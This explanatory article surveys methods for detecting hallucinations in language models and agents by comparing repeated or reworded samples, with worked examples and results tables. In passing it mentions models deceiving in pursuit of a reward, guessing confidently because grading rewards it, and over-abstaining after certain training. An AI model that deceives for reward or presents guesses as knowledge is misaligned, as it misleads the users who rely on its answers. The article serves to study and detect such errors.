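# Detecting hallucinations in LLM agents through repeated samples and patterns of behaviour

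## What confabulation is and why repeated samples can reveal it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce plausible text that is false or that the material supplied to them does not support. Researchers call this *hallucination*. It is hard to spot because an invented date reads exactly like a real one, and often there is no reliable reference to check it against. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error in the model's own behaviour, and the simplest way to find them is to ask the same question several times. A *consistency check* is any test that treats disagreement between repeated outputs as a sign of error.

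A small demonstration shows why repeated sampling might reveal confabulation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, in day-month format. The real date is in autumn, but the disagreement alone shows that at least two of the three answers are wrong.

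### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time rather than looking it up. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all possible answers form the model's output distribution, and a *sample* is one answer drawn from it. The random seed, a number that initializes the random draws, determines which answer is drawn.

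*Temperature* controls how much randomness enters sampling. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Close to zero, the top token wins nearly every time, so repeated answers will match whether or not they are well founded. For this reason, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used temperature 1 for the samples they compared and 0.1 for a separate answer that they treated as the model's best attempt.

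### Which errors are confabulations

Some definitions of hallucination are broader than others. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish output that contradicts the source text from output that adds something the source does not contain, and note that such additions can be true. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, also count logical contradictions as hallucinations.

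A *confabulation* is a hallucination that is arbitrary, so its content changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They distinguish confabulations from errors with other causes. A model whose training data repeat a common misconception will tend to repeat it too. A model may also deceive in pursuit of a reward, or apply the same faulty rule of reasoning to different problems. The distinction matters for repeated sampling because each of these other causes favours a particular falsehood regardless of the seed.

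The boundary is less clear in practice. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. The model receives text as tokens rather than letters, which makes it bad at counting letters, and a related model gets the count right by spelling the word out step by step. The wrong answers varied even though the model wasn't missing a fact. Variation is evidence that an answer is arbitrary, but it does not by itself identify the cause.

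### The argument from spread

A model asked where Marie Curie was born might put 97% of its probability on Warsaw, because that fact appears many times in its training data. For the birthplace of Thomas Averill, an imaginary Victorian railway surveyor mentioned in a few local records, the model has only general cues (English, nineteenth century, railways). It might put 30% on Derby, 25% on Leeds, 20% on Carlisle, 15% on York and 10% on Hull.

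The chance that two samples agree is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is about 94% for Curie and 22.5% for Averill. With five samples, all five name the same town about 86% of the time for Curie and about 0.4% of the time for Averill. These figures are invented, but in general most of the probability falls on one meaning when the model has learned the answer and spreads over several when it is guessing.

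Sampled answers should be compared by meaning rather than wording. "Warsaw" and "She was born in Warsaw, in Poland" give the same answer, but a check that compared strings would count them as a disagreement. The usual solution is to treat two answers as the same if, given the question, each *entails* the other, meaning that the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other. *Semantic entropy* builds on this to measure how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings.

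Comparing repeated samples relies on the assumption that wrong answers vary more than correct ones. This assumption suits birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one, but not yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. Even when many wrong answers are possible, the model may favour one of them. If it assigned an 80% probability to London for any English railwayman, two samples about Averill would agree at least 64% of the time even if the model had no information about him. In the extreme case, called a *self-consistent error*, the model gives a wrong answer with the same meaning in every sample. The assumption can also fail when a question has many correct answers. If the model is asked to name a river in Brazil, for example, different correct answers are not a sign of confabulation.

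The argument also holds only if the model's probabilities match its chances of being right. This match is called *calibration*, a term also used for the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that adjusts a model by rewarding good outputs. If that stage concentrates probability on one answer without making it more likely to be true, the samples will agree more than the model's accuracy warrants.

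*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, directly tests how far the premise holds for real models. Four leading models of late 2025 each answered the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark twice. Each model then acted as an *LLM judge* (a language model that grades the output of another model or, as here, its own) and decided whether its two answers to a question were consistent. Its first answer counted if they were, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores give one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention, so the share of wrong answers can be calculated by subtraction.

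| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Checking against a single extra answer removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. This may be because Opus 4.5 had already declined about a third of the questions unprompted, leaving the errors it makes more consistently, though the experiment did not test that. Many wrong answers still passed the check. Alansari and Luqman likewise warn that uncertainty-based methods in general often miss errors that a model makes with high confidence.

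The check also withholds some correct answers. It is a form of *selective prediction*, which means answering only when a score passes a threshold. The share of questions answered is called the *coverage*. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro's coverage fell from 99% to 70%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 72% to 87%.

### Why models guess at all

These detection methods would be unnecessary if models responded "I don't know" when they had no answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to both pretraining and post-training.

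In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. The rate of generated errors is at least about twice the rate of misclassification, minus small corrections. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can't tell valid statements from invalid ones about a person it has not read about. The result extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala (2023), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and these appear many times in the training text.

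Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 points, while "I don't know" scores zero. In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that even a blind guess has a positive expected score in multiple choice, but in open answers guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some signal better than noise.

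Training experiments support this. In *KARL* (2026), reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention, and hallucination rates were high. With a fixed scale of 1 for right, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong, early in training, models instead began to abstain too often. Moderate rewards for abstaining worked better in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), where they reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

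Models vary widely in how often they guess. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented names of microbial species, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. The models made up a classification in 33.6% of replies overall, and individual rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%.

### When the model is an agent

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, in which it writes a thought, chooses an action such as a search or tool call, and reads the result, called an observation. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, from first step to final answer, and its *trajectory* is the ordered record of its reasoning, actions and observations. Suppose a user asks an agent what Thomas Averill's father did for a living, and that Averill in fact came from Carlisle.

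| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Averill came from Derby. | Search the Derby baptism registers for "Averill" | Three entries, one for a Thomas in 1831 |
| 2 | The 1831 entry fits a Victorian surveyor. | Open the entry | Father: Samuel Averill, weaver |
| 3 | That answers the question. | Reply that the father was a weaver | None; the run ends |

Only the first thought is invented. The registers and the entry are real, and each later step is reasonable given what came before. But the final answer, which now includes an archival reference, is still about the wrong man.

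*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats the action at step *i* as a draw from a distribution that depends on the latest observation and on an environment state, which includes the log of everything the agent has done and read so far. "Averill came from Derby" enters that log at step 1 and then affects the odds of every later action. A consistency check that resampled only step 3 would get "weaver" again and again, because every sample starts from the same log. The sampling has to go back to step 1 to reveal the guess.

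Errors do not always persist. If the register had been empty, the agent might have looked elsewhere, and Oh and colleagues stress that an agent can reduce its uncertainty by asking the user or querying a database. But access to search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

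### Scoring a detector, and what counts as an error

Most studies of these methods report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means every wrong answer scores higher than every correct one.

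The number means little unless we know what the study counted as an error. Farquhar and colleagues counted every incorrect answer, including the consistent mistakes that their method cannot detect, so they regard their results as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. Agent studies usually define errors even more broadly and count any failed task. Oh and colleagues did this for two models on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated user in settings such as retail and telecoms. They tested measures based on token probabilities and *verbal confidence*, the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked, and found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.69. One of the two models succeeded on 96.5% of the telecoms tasks, so its figures there are based on very few failures.

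Those results are about task failure, not hallucination. An agent can fail without stating anything false, for example because a tool breaks, the user leaves out a date, or it runs out of steps. An agent can also invent a detail and still reach the right end state, in which case its hallucination is counted as a success.

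## Comparing several answers to the same question

Kalai and colleagues asked a model each SimpleQA question twice, so the two answers could only agree or disagree. Drawing more samples gives a finer score, which can distinguish a model that repeats itself nine times out of ten from one that gives a new answer every time. It also raises problems that can mostly be ignored when comparing two short answers, such as how to compare multi-paragraph answers and how to treat answers that only partly agree.

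### Checking a passage against further samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks long answers without a database of facts or the model's token probabilities, which users of services such as ChatGPT could not see at the time. It sends the same prompt to the model N more times and compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. A sentence scores close to 0 if the new answers support it and close to 1 if they do not. The score for the whole answer is the average over its sentences.

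The team tried five ways of comparing a sentence with a sampled passage. The most direct is to ask a language model whether the passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the mean over all samples. Suppose a passage about Thomas Averill, the imaginary railway surveyor, contains the sentence "Averill was born in Derby". If the model answers "yes" for 4 of 20 new passages and "no" for the other 16, the sentence scores 0.8.

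A variant that needs less computation replaces the language model with a small classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The software uses only the classifier's raw scores for entailment and contradiction, z_e and z_c, and computes the probability of contradiction as exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)). The question-answering variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answers them from the original passage and from each sample, and measures how often the answers differ. Another variant uses BERTScore, a measure of similarity between sentences, to find the sentence's closest match in each sample. The simplest variant counts words across the original and the samples and scores a sentence by its rarest word, because a name or date that occurs in just one of 21 passages is probably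 invented.

All five variants handle omissions poorly, because two passages about the same person need not cover the same facts. A sample that leaves out Averill's birthplace is not evidence that Derby is wrong, but the prompt variant counts the omission as a lack of support. A true but minor detail can therefore look suspicious.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, at temperature 0, and 20 further samples of each at temperature 1. Annotators checked all 1,908 sentences in the 238 articles and judged 39.9% to be entirely invented, 33.1% partly wrong and 27.0% accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences independently, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.75 on whether a sentence was accurate.

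The paper reports areas under the precision-recall curve, which are not comparable with AUROCs. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A random detector would score 73% here, the share of false sentences in the data. The second column below shows a harder test, which counts only entirely invented sentences as errors and leaves out 32 articles that GPT-3 made up from start to finish.

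| Method | All false sentences | Invented sentences, harder test | Correlation with human scores for whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0% | 29.7% | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2% | 38.9% | 0.57 |
| GPT-3's least likely token | 87.5% | 35.9% | 0.58 |
| BERTScore | 82.0% | 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3% | 40.1% | 0.61 |
| Rarest word | 85.6% | 41.0% | 0.65 |
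| NLI classifier | 92.5% | 45.2% | 0.74 |
| Language model prompt | 93.4% | 53.2% | 0.78 |

The prompt variant did best, but checking an eight-sentence article against 20 samples takes about 160 calls to a language model. Manakul and colleagues considered the NLI classifier more practical.

They also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The prompt variant's score over all false sentences hardly changed (93.6%), but its score on the harder test rose from 53.2% to 65.3%. Comparing samples was therefore almost as good as having a reference text for telling false sentences from true ones across all the articles, but clearly worse for finding the invented sentences in articles that were only partly made up. Current models produce partly made-up text far more often than GPT-3 did, so the harder test is the better guide to how the method would perform today.

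### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores one particular text, whereas semantic entropy gives a single score for all the sampled answers to a question. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the measure, and Farquhar and colleagues refined it in the journal *Nature* a year later. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Both studies used ten.
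2. Group the answers by meaning. The first answer starts a group. The software compares each later answer with one member of every existing group, adds it to a group if the two entail each other given the question, and otherwise starts a new group.
3. Estimate the probability p_k of each group and compute the entropy, H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Suppose ten answers about Averill's birthplace form groups of six (Derby), three (Leeds) and one (Carlisle). The three terms are −0.6 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.31, −0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.36 and −0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.23, so H is about 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible score for ten samples. The score does not identify the right answer, which in this example is Carlisle, the smallest group.

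Grouping answers by meaning matters because ordinary entropy treats every wording as a separate outcome. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94. Merging the first two answers reduces it to 0.33, which better reflects the model's combined probability of 0.9 for Paris.

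The simplest estimate of p_k is the share of samples in group k, as in the Averill example. Farquhar and colleagues call the entropy calculated this way discrete semantic entropy, and it requires only the text of the answers. If the model's token probabilities are available, the software can instead add the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one. Suppose the samples are "Derby" with probability 0.4, "He was born in Derby" with 0.2 and "Leeds" with 0.2. The groups have totals of 0.6 and 0.2, which become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling, and H is 0.56. Counting answers would give two thirds and one third, and an H of 0.64.

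Longer answers have lower total probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. They say that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. The discrete version, which doesn't need token probabilities, performed about as well as the version that uses them in their experiments, so they could use it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were unavailable.

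Scores from the 2023 and 2024 papers are on different scales. Kuhn and colleagues estimated the entropy as the plain average of −ln p_k over the groups, which gives a rare answer as much weight as a common one. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their formula gives 1.34, while weighting each group by its probability gives 0.90.

### How well it predicted wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions that the model must answer from memory, while CoQA supplies a paragraph that contains the answer. When the largest model got a TriviaQA question wrong, its ten samples contained 3.89 different meanings on average, compared with 1.89 when it got one right. On CoQA the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC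 of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the different meanings achieved 0.79 and 0.66, so on TriviaQA it worked nearly as well as semantic entropy.

The *Nature* study tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). GPT-3.5 judged entailment, and GPT-4 judged correctness by comparing each model's low-temperature answer with a reference answer. The AUROCs below are averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

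| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

P(True) prompts the model with its own sampled answers and a question about whether the main answer is true, then uses the probability of "true" as the confidence score. Embedding regression trains a classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal state. It performed worse when the training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training. Ordinary entropy also uses the probabilities of sampled answers but doesn't group them by meaning, so the gap of 0.10 between the two is a fair estimate of how much the grouping helps.

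Farquhar and colleagues withheld the reference passages included in some datasets because the models made too few mistakes with them. The results therefore concern false answers from memory. They do not show how well the method detects claims that conflict with a document the model was given, which is the more common problem for an agent that has just run a search.

### Splitting long answers into claims

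Comparing whole paragraphs for entailment would not work, since two biographies of the same person will almost never entail each other. Nor does it help to regenerate each sentence from the text before it. The new sentence may turn to the person's family where the old one described a career, and the entropy would then measure uncertainty about what to mention next. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by turning the paragraph back into questions:

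1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times.
4. The software computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

A claim that Averill was born in Derby might lead to the question "Where was Averill born?", so every sampled answer has to name a place. This avoids SelfCheckGPT's problem with omitted facts but requires 18 extra answers per claim. However, a model can refuse to answer, as GPT-4 often did. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided", the team assigned the maximum entropy.

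They tried the procedure on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of the 150 claims in the biographies, 45 were false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly ahead only after each method had discarded the most suspect fifth of the claims. The sample is small and covers only obscure people, about whom a model is especially likely to guess. The team traced most of the procedure's errors to the second step, where the generated questions sometimes missed the point of the claim.

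### Errors in grouping

The entropy is reliable only if the answers are grouped correctly. Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Putting ten equivalent answers into one group takes nine correct comparisons. If each had an independent 92.7% chance of being right, all nine would be right only about half the time. In practice, many samples repeat each other word for word, which makes the comparison easier. But if just one of the ten answers is put in a separate group, the score rises from 0 to 0.33.

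Sampled answers sometimes differ only in detail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 gave the full date, 1 October 1998, in some samples and only the year in others. The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. If four answers in ten gave only the year and the rest gave the full date, the score would be 0.67, even though no answers conflicted.

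For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would fix the BSkyB case, but it can also group answers that contradict each other. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", in that order. If the software compares each new answer only with the first member of a group, both dates match "1998" and all three answers end up in one group, with an entropy of 0. If the October date had come first, the March date would have contradicted it and started a new group, so the result can depend on the order of the samples.

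Partly correct answers cause problems under either rule. "Born in Derby in 1831" and "born in Derby in 1834" contradict each other, so they count as fully different even though they agree on the town. The entropy shows that the answers vary, but not that only the year does. Splitting answers into claims helps, provided each claim contains only one fact. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in SelfCheckGPT, which gives one score to a sentence that may mix true and false information.

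Errors on questions with several good answers are harder to fix, because the score can be misleading even when the grouping is correct. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found this on NQ-Open, whose questions come from real searches and often have more than one valid answer. For Mistral-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.745 on TriviaQA but only 0.657 on NQ-Open. Correct but different answers fell into separate groups and looked like guesses. Asking a more specific question, or asking for a complete list instead of one example, would reduce the problem.

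### How many samples, and at what temperature

Too few samples make an unsettled model look settled. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, three samples will all have that meaning 34% of the time, five samples 17% of the time and ten samples 3% of the time. Whenever all the samples agree, the entropy is 0. A small sample also limits the maximum discrete score. With two answers the score can only be 0 or 0.69, and with the four used for each biography question it cannot exceed 1.39.

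More samples bring diminishing returns. In the SelfCheckGPT test, the prompt variant's correlation with human scores was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with twenty. The word-counting variants needed the most samples before their performance levelled off. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough for semantic entropy, and that its lead over ordinary entropy grew with more samples. Later studies commonly use five to ten.

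The right temperature is less clear. Near zero, a model tends to repeat the same answer even when it is guessing, while a high temperature makes even well-learned answers vary. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, their entropy is 0.90, but it falls to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 1.04 at temperature 2, although the model's knowledge is the same. A threshold chosen at one temperature will therefore give the wrong results at another.

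Kuhn and colleagues measured the trade-off on TriviaQA and got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1.0 and reported that the method was not very sensitive to the sampling settings. They also restricted each draw to the 50 most likely tokens and to the smallest set of tokens that covered 90% of the probability. This removes the least likely continuations, so their samples were less random than a temperature of 1.0 alone would make them.

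Raising the temperature does not reliably expose errors that a model repeats every time. Li and colleagues compared several ways of increasing variety during sampling, including higher temperatures, with retraining the model on many different phrasings of correct answers. Retraining consistently gave better detection, but it also changes the model itself and in some cases made it less accurate. On TriviaQA, supervised retraining lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 69% to 61%, though a version based on preferences between sets of answers left it unchanged.

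### Graded similarity instead of groups

Several methods score the similarity of each pair of answers from 0 to 1 instead of deciding only whether they match. The score is usually the NLI classifier's probability that one answer entails the other, averaged over the two directions. For m answers, the scores form an m × m matrix W with ones on the diagonal.

*Generating with Confidence* (2023) derives several uncertainty scores from this table. The degree of an answer is the sum of its row in W, which is high if many other answers resemble it. The degree-based score is one minus the average of all the entries in W. If every similarity is 0 or 1, this is the chance that two samples drawn at random, with replacement, disagree. For ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, it is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54.

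A second score from the same work generalizes the number of groups, as *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) explains. The answers form a network in which the matrix W gives the strength of each link, and the diagonal matrix D gives each answer's total link strength. The score is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the normalized Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). Each completely separate group adds exactly 1 to the score, and groups that partly resemble each other add less.

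*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) instead generalizes semantic entropy. It turns the similarities into a kernel, a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and scales it so that the eigenvalues λ sum to one. It then computes the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ ln λ. With the simplest kernel, the similarity matrix W divided by the number of answers m, and similarities of 0 or 1, the nonzero eigenvalues are the group shares, so the result equals discrete semantic entropy.

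The difference appears when answers partly agree. Suppose six answers give Averill's birth as "Derby, 1831", three as "Derby, 1834" and one as "Leeds, 1829". The middle column below shows the results of treating these three versions as entirely distinct, and the last column shows the results of giving the two Derby versions a similarity of 0.5.

| Measure | All three distinct | Derby answers half similar |
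|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Degree-based score | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Eigenvalue score | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The graded scores fall because most of the samples agree on the town, which strict grouping cannot capture. The table can also be used to score individual answers. An answer with a high degree is supported by the others, so a system could choose it as its reply. Another score, eccentricity, uses eigenvectors of the Laplacian to place each answer in space and measures how far it lies from the centre. *Generating with Confidence* warns that the raw confidence scores are hard to interpret and need calibrating before they are read as probabilities.

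Graded methods avoid errors in grouping but depend on the similarity measure. *CSS* (2024), for example, computes the same degree and eigenvalue scores using the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, instead of an entailment classifier. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, review several graded methods and conclude that they improve detection but remain sensitive to the choice of similarity function. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that semantic entropy, the Laplacian scores and kernel language entropy can all come from one matrix of entailment probabilities. After computing that matrix for one score, the software can add the others with little extra computation and combine them, so there is little reason to pick just one.

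### Results from 2025 and 2026

Performance is generally weaker in newer tests than in the *Nature* study. Li and colleagues compared several methods on three open chat models. They drew nine samples at temperature 0.8 and counted the model's low-temperature answer as wrong if it didn't match the reference answer. These are the AUROCs before any retraining.

| Model | Method | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ-Open |
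|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.745 | 0.708 | 0.657 |
| Mistral-7B | SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant | 0.685 | 0.548 | 0.588 |
| Llama 3 8B | Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| Llama 3 8B | SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant | 0.758 | 0.630 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3 8B | Kernel language entropy | 0.760 | 0.670 | 0.710 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.732 | 0.692 | 0.715 |
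| Qwen2.5-7B | SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant | 0.707 | 0.711 | 0.725 |

Semantic entropy clearly beat the SelfCheckGPT variant on Mistral-7B, but the two were much closer on Qwen2.5-7B. Kernel language entropy did better than semantic entropy on NQ-Open and worse on the other two datasets. This fits the idea that graded similarity helps when a question has several good answers, but it comes from a single model. Small gaps in this table deserve little weight. The paper lists a second set of results for semantic entropy on Qwen2.5-7B (0.766, 0.646 and 0.629), which differ from the first by up to 0.09.

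A check with AUROCs like these still misses many wrong answers. In the same study, when the threshold was set so that 80% of correct answers passed, 33.7% of the wrong answers on NQ-Open and 30.3% of those on SQuAD also passed.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for semantic entropy with two newer models. On Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.696 on TriviaQA and 0.716 on CSQA, a set of questions in Chinese. On ERNIE-21B-A3B, a larger model from Baidu, it was 0.751 and 0.774. When all the samples for a question fall into one group, semantic entropy is 0, so it cannot rank those answers. The team therefore replaced the probabilities with logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. This raised the four AUROCs by 0.03 to 0.06, but it requires access to the model's internals, which discrete semantic entropy does not.

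Results were worse for very small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) collected 600 responses from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and compared five samples per question. A method that split each answer into claims and measured how many the samples shared reached an AUROC of 0.638, below the 0.688 that the models achieved by evaluating their own answers. Semantic entropy was higher for correct responses than for hallucinated ones, the opposite of what it should be. This may be partly because the study pooled three subject areas whose hallucination rates differed by a factor of 37. If questions in an area with few hallucinations invite varied answers, pooling can reverse the ranking even when semantic entropy works within each area.

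The studies used different models, prompts and ways of marking answers, so we can't conclude from these numbers that semantic entropy has become less effective over time. All three newer tests also used open models that are small by current standards. The closest evidence for leading commercial models is still the two-answer SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues.

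## Rewording the question

Semantic entropy and the other methods above send the model the same prompt every time, so they only measure how consistent its answers are for that prompt. Rewording the question may produce a different answer that is just as stable. Suppose the prompt "Where was Thomas Averill born?" gives "Derby" 95% of the time and "Leeds" 5% of the time, while "What was Thomas Averill's birthplace?" gives "Derby" 10% of the time and "Leeds" 90%. Two samples from the first prompt agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), but a sample from the first prompt agrees with a sample from the second only 14% of the time (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90).

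Like the random seed, the wording of a question should not affect the answer as long as the meaning stays the same. An answer that changes with the wording is therefore arbitrary, even if it never changes with the seed, so rewording can catch confabulations that resampling misses.

### Cross-checking equivalent questions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, built a detector on this idea. It starts from a question and the model's answer to it:

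1. A language model writes several questions with the same meaning as the original. The experiments used ten.
2. It compares each new question with the original and discards any that are not equivalent.
3. The model under test answers each remaining question, once each in the experiments.
4. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original pair. Equivalent pairs score 0 and others score 1. The average is the question-level score, Z_Q.
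5. A second model answers the original question and the reworded ones. The same comparison gives two more averages, Z_M for the original question and Z_QM for the reworded ones.

The final score is Z_Q + λ(Z_M + Z_QM), where λ sets the weight of the second model and is normally 1. Step 4 compares whole question-and-answer pairs because opposite answers to differently worded questions can make the same claim. Answering "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as answering "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?"

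The number 3691 comes from an example in the paper. ChatGPT had said that it was not prime.

| Question | New answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Is 3691 a prime number?" (asked three times) | No, all three times | 0 |
| "Is the number 3691 prime?" | Yes | 1 |
| "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" | Yes | 1 |
| "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" | Yes | 1 |

Resampling gives a score of 0 and passes the answer, while rewording gives 1 and correctly flags it, since 3691 is prime. However, two of the repeated answers gave 7 and 13 as factors and the third gave 7 and 19, so a check that also compared the reasons would have found a disagreement.

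The main tests used GPT-3.5. The last column below adds Guanaco-33B, an open model, as the second model.

| Test | Measure | Resampling | Rewording | Rewording and second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | AUROC | 0.659 | 0.994 | – |
| US senators | AUROC | 0.561 | 0.997 | – |
| Prime numbers, false answers only | Share caught | 48.2% | 93.2% | 99.4% |
| US senators, false answers only | Share caught | 29.6% | 97.0% | 85.6% |
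| HotpotQA | AUROC | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.870 |
| NQ-Open | AUROC | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.772 |

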